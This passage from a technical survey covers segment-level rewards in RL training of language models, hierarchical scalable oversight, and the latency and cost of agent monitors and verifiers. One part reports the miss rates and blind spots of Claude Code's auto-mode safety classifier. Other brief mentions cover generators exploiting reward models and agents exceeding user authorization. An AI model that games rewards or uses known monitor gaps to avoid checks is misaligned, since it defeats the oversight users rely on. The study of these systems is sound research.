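Coarse groups could save labels, because a labeller using only the window of four would label two steps instead of seven. This method doesn't save any, since its training data also include all the original single-step labels.

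### Rewards for segments during reinforcement learning

Merging steps helps train a separate verifier. Reinforcement learning does not need one if a program can check the final answers, because rollouts measure how much each part of a solution helped. Researchers must still choose how many parts to test.

GRPO, described earlier, gives every token in a solution the same credit. PPO, an older method, instead trains a second model, the critic, to predict the chance of success after every token. The critic is usually as large as the generator, and its predictions are often unreliable.

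VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic with rollouts. It splits a solution at line breaks, and the generator writes several rollouts from each boundary. Each step's credit is its advantage, the change in success rate that Jia and colleagues proved safe to use as a step reward. If 3 of 9 rollouts succeed from the start of a step and 6 of 9 succeed from its end, every token in the step gets a credit of +0.33, even if the solution later fails.

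This requires a lot of computation because of the rollouts. By the formula for rollout labels, nine rollouts from each of the seven boundaries inside an eight-step solution generate as much text as 31.5 complete solutions. Dividing the solution into three segments of equal length leaves only two inner boundaries, which reduces the total to nine complete solutions.

In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how far they could reduce the number of boundaries between segments. Their method, SPO, marks each token to which the generator gave a probability below 0.9 as a cutpoint, and ends a segment after every fifth cutpoint. A segment doesn't have to be a complete thought.

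Between cutpoints, the generator's next token is almost certain, so its chance of success hardly changes and rollouts there add little information. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to multiply the price of a maple tree by 24 trees but used 600, the number of pine trees. The model's prediction was uncertain at the digit 6, so that token was a cutpoint. The next line contained no cutpoints, but VinePPO would still have run rollouts from both ends of it.

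Ni and colleagues found that such uncertainty predicts errors poorly. SPO uses it for the easier task of finding where the solution could have gone differently, and then uses rollouts to measure whether the choice made there mattered.

A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with SPO on GSM8K reached 56.7%, about six points above PPO and 11 above GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and spent less time generating training solutions. Solutions averaged fewer than three segments. Shortening segments to two cutpoints each improved results only slightly, while lengthening them to 100 cutpoints, which in practice means one reward for the whole solution, made results much worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, SPO matched VinePPO with far fewer segments.

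Much of the lead over GRPO doesn't come from segment rewards, though. SPO also applies its credit only to the cutpoint tokens and ignores the others, which needs no rollouts. Guo and colleagues tried this masking with both methods:

| Reward | Credit to all tokens | Credit to cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| One per solution (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| One per segment (SPO) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Masking alone raised GRPO's score by 7.9 points. When both methods used masking, segment rewards added only 3.1 points. It therefore makes sense for a developer with limited compute to try masking first.

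### Reusing the rollouts

VinePPO and the basic version of SPO discard their rollouts after estimating the success rate. This is too wasteful when solutions are thousands of tokens long, so Guo and colleagues designed a second version of SPO that also trains on the rollouts.

The method builds a tree of solutions to each question. The generator writes six openings of a fixed length, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, for a total of 216 complete solutions. Working back from the finished answers, the method sets the value of each partial solution to the average value of its continuations. Each segment's credit is its value minus the average value of the six segments written from the same point.

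Because solutions in the tree share their openings, the generator writes less text than it would for separate solutions. If all three parts are equally long, it writes 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 segments, while 216 separate solutions would take 648, about two and a half times as many. To avoid overfitting to a few questions, the team spreads each question's solutions over eight rounds of training.

They compared the tree method with GRPO using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. GRPO sampled only eight solutions per question, but the tree method was ahead on MATH-500 throughout training for the same running time. The next table shows the final accuracies for different limits on answer length.

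| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | SPO with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's lead over GRPO is 11.6 points with the shortest token limit and only 0.8 with the longest. Segment rewards therefore seem to have taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find. This still helps users, who wait less for a short answer. The team also used masking for SPO but not for GRPO, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the segments.

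### Short rollouts and a charge for length

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for shorter answers in *SHAPE*. Their method divides a solution into eight or 16 segments at points where the generator's entropy is high. At each boundary, it makes the generator stop and answer immediately, eight times, using at most 16 tokens each time.

These rollouts use little computation. With eight segments, they total about 1,000 tokens per solution, while the solutions average several thousand. Training with eight segments took 1.17 times as long as training with one. Using 16 or 24 segments did not clearly improve accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested.

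A forced answer shows whether the generator can already answer, while a full rollout, as used in VinePPO, shows whether it will eventually succeed. With forced answers, an opening that sets up the problem correctly may therefore earn no credit until later steps turn it into an answer.

If Φ is the share of forced answers that are right and R is 1 for a solution that ends correctly and 0 otherwise, the credit for segment k is:

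$$A_k = R + 0.3\,\left(\gamma_k\,\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The factor γ_k is close to 1 for a very short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one. If a segment raises Φ from 0.25 to 0.5, the term in brackets is 0.25 for a very short segment and 0.2 for a long one. If it raises Φ from 0.625 to 0.875, the values are 0.25 and about 0.16. Length therefore lowers the term more when the generator is already close to the answer, which discourages it from checking a nearly certain result over and over.

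If γ falls much below 0.9, long segments can be penalized for making progress. With eight forced answers, Φ can rise from 7/8 to 1. A long segment that achieves this gets +0.025 from the term in brackets at γ = 0.9, but would get −0.075 at γ = 0.8. Accuracy collapsed when Ai and colleagues let γ fall to 0.7.

The experiments compared SHAPE with GRPO and MRT, an earlier method that also tests segments with rollouts. Accuracy and length are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

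| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

SHAPE shortened answers by 23% to 32% compared with GRPO and gained about three points of accuracy. If each token takes the same time to write, users would wait about a quarter to a third less. MRT had already achieved 60% to 76% of the reduction in length, so SHAPE's main advantage over MRT is accuracy. SHAPE needs no verifier when the model is in use, and a developer pays for the rollouts only once.

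SHAPE's gain over MRT may come from how it assigns credit. For a correct solution, MRT gives each segment a bonus that grows as success looks less likely at that point, in effect 1 − Φ. If Φ is 0.5 at three boundaries in a row, the bonuses add up to 1.5. If Φ drops to 0.1 at the second boundary and then recovers, they add up to 1.9. The generator can therefore earn more by lowering its chance of success and then recovering. SHAPE rewards the change in Φ, so the fall of 0.4 cancels the recovery. During training, falls in Φ became steadily less common with SHAPE, while with MRT they spiked near the end.

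The exact position of the boundaries mattered little. Replacing the entropy rule with ordinary delimiters lowered accuracy on one competition set from 37.1% to 36.8%, a drop of less than one problem out of 30.

### Estimating segment values without rollouts

Segments can also make a critic easier to train, which would remove the need for rollouts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, bring back PPO's critic but train it to predict success only at segment boundaries. They argue that predictions made mid-thought are mostly noise. All tokens in a segment receive the same credit.

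They tested the method, SAPO, on problems that combine text and images. Averages are over six benchmarks:

| Generator | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 30.2% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 46.9% |

SAPO clearly beat PPO, but its lead over GRPO shrank from 2.3 points with the smaller model to 0.9 with the larger one. On text-only mathematics, Gao and colleagues report leads of 2.6 to 4.1 points over VinePPO and 4.8 to 6.0 over SPO. They took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of these leads.

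SAPO rewards segments that average little more than three tokens, far shorter than the coherent reasoning steps the team says it rewards. It places a boundary at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. When the team used whole lines as segments instead, accuracy on the geometry test fell from 52.8% to 41.6%, slightly below that of the untrained model. On two other test sets, whole lines scored 1.2 and 3.7 points lower than the short segments. These results are stronger evidence for grouping tokens than for grouping steps.

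The 30% setting was the best of several values tried on the geometry test, which somewhat inflates the result there. It also had the best average on four more general benchmarks, but beat GRPO by only about one point.

SAPO avoids the rollouts of VinePPO and SPO, but it needs memory and computation for the critic. Using fewer boundaries hardly reduces that computation, because the critic still reads every token. The paper reports no timings, so it's unclear whether a critic or a small number of rollouts takes less computation. SAPO doesn't shorten answers either. Its answers stayed longer during training than PPO's, which quickly became very short.

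### Outputs too long for one judge

These segment-reward methods all depend on a program that can check the final answer. For an essay or a large piece of software, there may be no such program, and the output may be too long for a person to judge reliably. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether people can still supervise such long outputs in parts.

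In this model, an output has H_h parts of H_l steps each, and a labeller can judge a stretch no longer than the larger of H_h and H_l. A high-level policy sets a goal for each part, such as the next argument in an essay, and low-level policies carry out the goals. If a 400-step output is divided into 20 parts of 20 steps, nobody has to judge more than 20 steps at a time.

The key assumptions are that a supplied function turns each high-level decision into a definite goal and that some low-level policy can always reach that goal within the H_l steps. The value of the whole output must also be the sum of the values of its steps.

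If labellers give numerical scores, they need to judge only the low-level work. The scores for a part add up to its value, and these values show the high-level policy which goals are worth choosing. But a low-level policy that cares only about its own score might write a brilliant paragraph that leaves the next argument with nothing to build on. Yan and Lipton prevent this with a bonus κ for ending exactly at the goal:

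$$\text{reward for a part} = \sum_{j=1}^{H_l} r_j + \kappa\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}], \qquad \kappa \ge 2H_hH_l$$

If each step is worth at most 1, a part of 20 steps can earn at most 20 from its steps, while the bonus for reaching the goal is at least 800, so step rewards cannot make up for missing the goal. Once the low-level policies reach their goals reliably, the high-level policy can plan as if they always do.

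The guarantee limits regret, the total value lost compared with the best policy of this kind. Overall regret is at most roughly the sum of the regrets in the separate sub-tasks, so errors add up instead of multiplying. With a standard learning algorithm, overall regret grows as the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts cut the average loss per attempt by about half.

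People often find comparing easier than scoring, but comparisons carry less information. If labellers only say which of two versions of an argument is better, their feedback doesn't show whether the argument was worth making. Yan and Lipton prove that no amount of this low-level feedback is enough in general, so labellers must sometimes compare outlines as well.

A labeller comparing outlines has to imagine how well the low-level policies will carry them out. The labeller can judge the outlines by the policies' current ability, which means keeping track of it, or assume perfect execution, which is easier but biased as long as the policies are imperfect. The part of the error that depends on the number of low-level comparisons, N_l, shrinks as N_l^(−1/2) if labellers judge by current ability and as N_l^(−1/4) if they assume perfect execution. Halving that part of the error takes four times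 as many comparisons with the first method and 16 times as many with the second.

### When sub-tasks do not separate

The guarantee covers only the best policy under the goals supplied, so if the outline is bad, the method learns to follow a bad outline well. Yan and Lipton suggest trying several goal functions and keeping the one that works best, but this helps only if at least one of them is good.

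If a goal isn't always reachable, the high-level policy plans from states that the low-level work never produces. The large bonus is then harmful too, because it outweighs the quality of the steps even when the goal was unrealistic. For example, a programmer's plan might call for a helper function that can't be written in the space allowed, and the rest of the plan would depend on a function that doesn't exist.

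A subtler failure occurs when parts depend on one another in ways the goals don't capture. Two chapters may each be good but contradict each other. A labeller who reads one chapter at a time will miss this unless the description of the starting point includes the relevant earlier text. In a long document, that can be nearly everything before the chapter, which is more than the labeller can judge. Similarly, one invalid part makes a whole proof invalid, so the proof's value isn't the sum of the values of its parts.

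The bound also sums regret over all distinct sub-tasks, so it is most useful when sub-tasks recur, as identical rooms do in a maze. Like the theorem of Jia and colleagues, it gives only a weak guarantee for language models unless the learner can treat similar texts as equivalent.

Even when the assumptions hold, dividing the task makes each judgement smaller but does not reduce the total work. With numerical scores, labellers still cover all 400 steps of every training attempt, 20 at a time. The benefit is that their judgements of these smaller groups are reliable, whereas a single judgement of all 400 steps would not be.

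### Which costs each method reduces

The table compares the methods by the three costs of step-level supervision. VinePPO, SPO, SHAPE and SAPO need no step labels. GRPO doesn't need them either, so these four methods save labels only compared with training a PRM.

| Method | Labels | Training compute | Delay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM with node compression | More examples from the same labels | 1.4% more, including the tree search | Unchanged, since it scores every step |
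| Coarse-to-fine PRM | More examples from the same labels | More examples to train on | No saving from the merging itself |
| VinePPO | Answer checks only | Much more, for rollouts at every step | No verifier needed |
| SPO | Answer checks only | Less than VinePPO, more per solution than GRPO | Shorter answers with the tree version |
| SHAPE | Answer checks only | 17% more with eight segments than with one | Answers 23% to 32% shorter than with GRPO |
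| SAPO | Answer checks only | No extra rollouts, but a second model | No saving shown |
| Hierarchical feedback (Yan and Lipton) | Smaller judgements, not fewer | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these experiments tested a verifier that scores a whole group of steps in one call while the generator is working. Delays fell because the generators learned to write less, and the evidence comes only from models with at most 4 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with known answers.

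## Timings and cost reports from agents and large training runs

Some of an agent's actions, such as booking a flight, can't be undone. Checking an action before it takes effect can prevent irreversible damage, but the agent has to wait for the check to finish.

### A reviewer for every tool call

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) measured this wait in *Reinforced Agent*. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, proposed tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. A second copy of GPT-4o reviewed each call before it ran. If the reviewer objected, the agent revised the call, for up to five rounds. They tested this setup on BFCL, a benchmark of single requests, and τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations of about 40 turns.

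| Task | Measure | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s | 6.2 |
| | Median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s | 5.6 |
| | 95th percentile | 3.53 s | 22.1 s | 6.3 |
| Conversation | Mean | 158.7 s | 384.3 s | 2.4 |
| | Median | 116.2 s | 259.0 s | 2.2 |
| | 95th percentile | 469.1 s | 988.0 s | 2.1 |

In Ta and colleagues' figures, the reviewer added 6.6 seconds to a single request and 225.6 seconds to a conversation, or about 5.6 seconds per turn. The ratio was lower for conversations because a nearly equal delay was added to turns that already took four seconds. The figures don't support the paper's explanation that the reviewer's overhead is spread over many turns. As in the earlier latency formula, the total delay grew with the number of checks.

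The reviewer ran an average of 1.33 times per single request and 0.96 times per conversation turn. Each review therefore added about 5.0 seconds for single requests and 5.9 seconds for conversations, including any time the agent spent revising its call. In the slowest 5% of conversations, customers would have waited more than 16 minutes in total, compared with nearly eight minutes without the reviewer.

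Accuracy gains were uneven. With the same reviewer model and a basic prompt, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.4% on single requests that a tool could handle, and from 84.9% to 89.6% on requests that no available tool could handle. The average for conversations rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but all of that gain came from the telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Airline and retail results fell slightly.

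Some of the delay was avoidable. In 23% of the single-request cases, the reviewer requested pointless changes, for example because a call that hadn't run yet showed no results. A short instruction in its prompt reduced that share to 8%.

Ta and colleagues also tried o3-mini, a reasoning model, as the reviewer, and measured accuracy rose by about a point. They report that the reviewer corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers, which they present as a benefit three times as large as the risk. Those percentages probably cover only some of the cases, such as those where the reviewer asked for a change. If they covered every case, and the agent was right 91 times out of 100, the reviewer would fix about three answers and spoil about eleven, which would lower accuracy.

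### Advice to coding agents every few steps

Checking less often suits agents that run for a hundred steps or more. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired coding agents with a critic, a generative verifier that reads the work so far every five or ten steps. The critic looks for 12 types of error, such as repeating a failed command, and then gives a sentence or two of advice. They evaluated the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass, and limited each run to 150 steps.

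The next table shows the share of issues fixed with no critic, with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and with the same critic after training. The last two columns show how often the agent submitted its work before running out of steps.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Submitted, no critic | Submitted, trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
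| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Some of the gain probably comes from a reminder. After step 100, the system tells the critic how many steps remain and asks it to recommend submitting finished work. The reminder matters most for GLM-4.7-Flash, which submitted only 36% of its work without a critic. Even the untrained critic produced more than half of that model's total gain. But the trained critic also raised o3-mini's success rate by nine points, although o3-mini almost always submitted in time without it.

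A critic can also lower the total cost if it saves the agent enough steps. With an 8-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-Next fixed 25.2% of the issues instead of 20.0%. The average cost per task, including the critic, fell from $0.08 to $0.03, and the cost per fixed issue fell from $0.40 to $0.12. With Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B went from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28, and the cost per fixed issue rose from about $0.57 to $1.04. Gandhi and colleagues calculated these costs from public token prices, so the figures don't reflect delay.

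The best kind of advice depended on the critic. The 8-billion-parameter critic did slightly better when it learned to give only general direction than when it also learned to suggest specific commands. The differences were 0.6 and 1.2 points with the two Qwen agents, or three and six issues out of 500. With Opus as the critic, detailed advice worked far better. Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of issues with detailed advice and 26.8% with general advice. But the agents often copied from the critic. In a sample of 50 tasks, 23 of the final fixes took more than 30% of their lines from detailed advice, compared with one when the advice was general.

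For each entry, Gandhi and colleagues report whichever interval, five or ten steps, gave the better result. Their main results therefore don't show how the longer interval affects accuracy or how much money it saves.

### Checking every action but seldom stepping in

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiSentinel, a small checker that reads every action before it runs but steps in only when this is likely to help finish the task. It can let the action through, send it back with advice, or pause to ask a person. For the training labels, a larger teacher model that could see what happened next judged recorded actions. Human reviewers then removed a quarter of the proposed interventions, often because the agent was recovering by itself. HiSentinel learned to match the remaining labels without seeing later events.

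The researchers compared it with two methods that used the same 1.7-billion-parameter model without this training. One checked every action, and the other, Gandhi's earlier SWE-PRM method, gave advice every five steps. The agent was Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, working on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Interventions | Judged helpful | Tasks gained and lost |
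|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 15 | 290,000 | | | |
| Untrained, every action | 16 | 450,000 | 24 | 1 | +1, −0 |
| SWE-PRM, every five steps | 10 | 350,000 | 284 | 3 | +1, −6 |
| HiSentinel | 22 | 430,000 | 242 | 109 | +8, −1 |

HiSentinel and SWE-PRM stepped in about equally often, so the difference comes from the quality of their interventions. The comparison puts SWE-PRM at a disadvantage because it had to use a very small model here. With SWE-PRM using an even smaller model of 0.6 billion parameters, the agent solved 16 tasks. The results are also noisy. If HiSentinel made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight tasks gained and one lost would occur about 4% of the time. With Gandhi's trained critic, the agent solved 14 tasks, one fewer than with no checker, although the critic had helped all six agents in its own study.

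The token counts also seem to understate the computation required. Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues report that HiSentinel alone processed 382,000 tokens per task. That would leave only 48,000 of the 430,000 for the agent, which used 290,000 without help. The agent uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so reading 382,000 tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter checker would take about three-quarters as much arithmetic as the agent's unaided work.

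Caching helped much less here than in the worked example on compute. HiSentinel can process at most about 16,000 tokens at a time, so in long sessions the system has to drop the oldest text, which changes the start of the input and makes the stored results useless. The cache covered 86% of the text in calls that needed no cutting, but 3% in the nearly half of calls that did. Overall, the checker processed 22% fewer tokens, and the average task still took about 760 seconds. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to slight changes in the checker's decisions.

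### Checking while the agent keeps working

*FLARE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter verifier for coding agents that avoids most of the waiting by reviewing the action the agent has just completed while the agent drafts the next one. If the verifier finds a critical error, the agent discards the draft and writes another using the diagnosis. The completed action isn't undone, so the method is better suited to file edits, which can be reversed, than to payments.

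On tasks that agents had already failed once, one attempt guided by the verifier succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.8% for one fresh attempt and 13.7% for five. The paper reports a fivefold saving in tokens, because the guided attempt took 12,517 tokens of agent output and the five fresh attempts took 66,711. However, the 66,711 tokens include the original failed attempt. Without it, five attempts would take about 55,600 tokens, 4.4 times as many as the guided one.

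A guided attempt was slightly longer than a fresh one, at 12,517 tokens against about 11,100, so the saving comes from needing fewer attempts. The counts leave out everything the verifier read and wrote, as well as any delay, so they can't show how much time the overlap saves. They also can't be ranked against the results of the other two coding studies, because one measures cost in dollars and the other counts total tokens.

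### A fast filter and a slower check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a cascade that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in place of the user. Otherwise, the user has to confirm commands and file changes. Users had been accepting 93% of these confirmation requests, often without paying close attention.

Many actions skip the model-based check. File reads and searches run immediately because they can't change anything, and so do edits inside the project folder, because users can review and reverse them. This rule selects which actions to check by how much harm they could do, whereas the cascades in the section on choosing steps used how uncertain a model was.

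The remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that answers with a single token and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
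| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. Of every 1,000 harmless actions, the filter flags 85, and the slower check then releases 81 of those 85. About one action in 12 therefore needs written reasoning, and for those the model can reuse nearly all the text it has already processed. Anthropic doesn't report the delays in seconds.

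The slower check can only release actions that the filter flagged, so it reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. No later check examines the actions the filter passes. Rajput and colleagues measured the same weakness in cascades that check whole answers. The 17% figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

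False alarms cause little disruption because a blocked agent can try another approach. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The system stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports fewer harmful actions than with manual approval, and a block rate that stayed flat as sessions got longer. The evidence on harm comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that a safety system flagged and a model then graded. If users chose the mode themselves, differences between the two groups could explain part of the result.

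### What training teams reported

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping PRMs in its January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, reliable labels are hard to get, since models make labeling mistakes and people can't label enough steps. Third, the generator learns to exploit a PRM, so the team would have to keep retraining it, which takes extra compute and complicates the training.

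Automatic labelling has improved since then, and an agent's actions provide ready-made steps. The third reason still holds, as the cheating in *ScalePRM* showed. But DeepSeek's account contains no matched run with a PRM, so we can't tell from it how much the extra compute would have improved accuracy. Developers of large models seldom publish such a comparison, because it means paying for a second run. Comparing results from different developers is no substitute, since their data, hardware and prompts also differ.

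Smaller studies do include comparisons, and two of them found step rewards useless or harmful. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions by querying a database of facts. The team subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward each time it used a term it had never seen in the database or sent a query that timed out, with a maximum total penalty of 0.5. Final performance fell, whether the penalties applied throughout training or only in the second phase. The team suspects the penalties discouraged exploration that would eventually have led to right answers.

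Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many more designs. Their models had to solve chains of price equations or logical rules, or recognize that some information was missing. The team split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line break or special tag, and scored the steps with a language model, by comparing intermediate values with known ones, or by entropy. They also combined step and outcome rewards in several ways. None of these designs helped any of the three models on either dataset.

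Noisy labels are a less likely explanation for the failure of scores based on known values. However, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues give no accuracies for these runs. Adding a known correct solution to each group of attempts did help. On the price problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone always answered "Unknown", which was right half the time. With the added solutions, it reached 99.3% accuracy. Like *VeriGate*, this method addresses groups in which every attempt fails, but it requires a full correct solution to every problem.

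*FLARE* compares two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their reward. The average success rate on four coding benchmarks was 37.8% with outcome rewards alone and 41.2% when the verifier's step scores were added. The method averages these scores over the whole attempt and gives every token the same credit, so the agent learns which attempts were better but not which steps.

Unlike the fixed penalties in *KnowCoder-A1*, these scores depend on how much each type of error lowers the success rate. The team restarted recorded attempts from many points and measured how often they succeeded. If 40% of restarts succeed overall but only 10% succeed after a certain type of error, that error gets a weight of (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4, or 0.75. An error that doesn't lower the success rate gets a weight of zero, which may explain why the scores did not discourage useful exploration. The two runs made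 the same number of attempts, but the verifier also had to read every step of each one, so the better result took more compute.

Step feedback can also improve the examples that an agent learns to imitate. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses it to build training examples for coding agents. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained on these examples scored 2.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on the same number of examples from earlier methods. It also cost $0.07 less per task because its solutions were shorter.

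Outcome feedback also takes extra work when no simple program can check the result. An agent that operates a computer may leave the screen looking right without having saved the file, so a verifier has to open the file after every training attempt. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide what to inspect and when to stop, while a second model carries out the inspections. If a task requires notes on every slide, for example, the first model can stop the inspection once one slide is found without notes, because that is enough to prove failure.

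Training rewarded correct verdicts more, and penalized wrong ones more, when the model hadn't inspected anything. The trained model's verdicts were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with worked examples, and its inspections used 48% to 60% fewer tokens. Using its verdicts as rewards raised an agent's success rate by 3.2 percentage points, or nine tasks out of 280.
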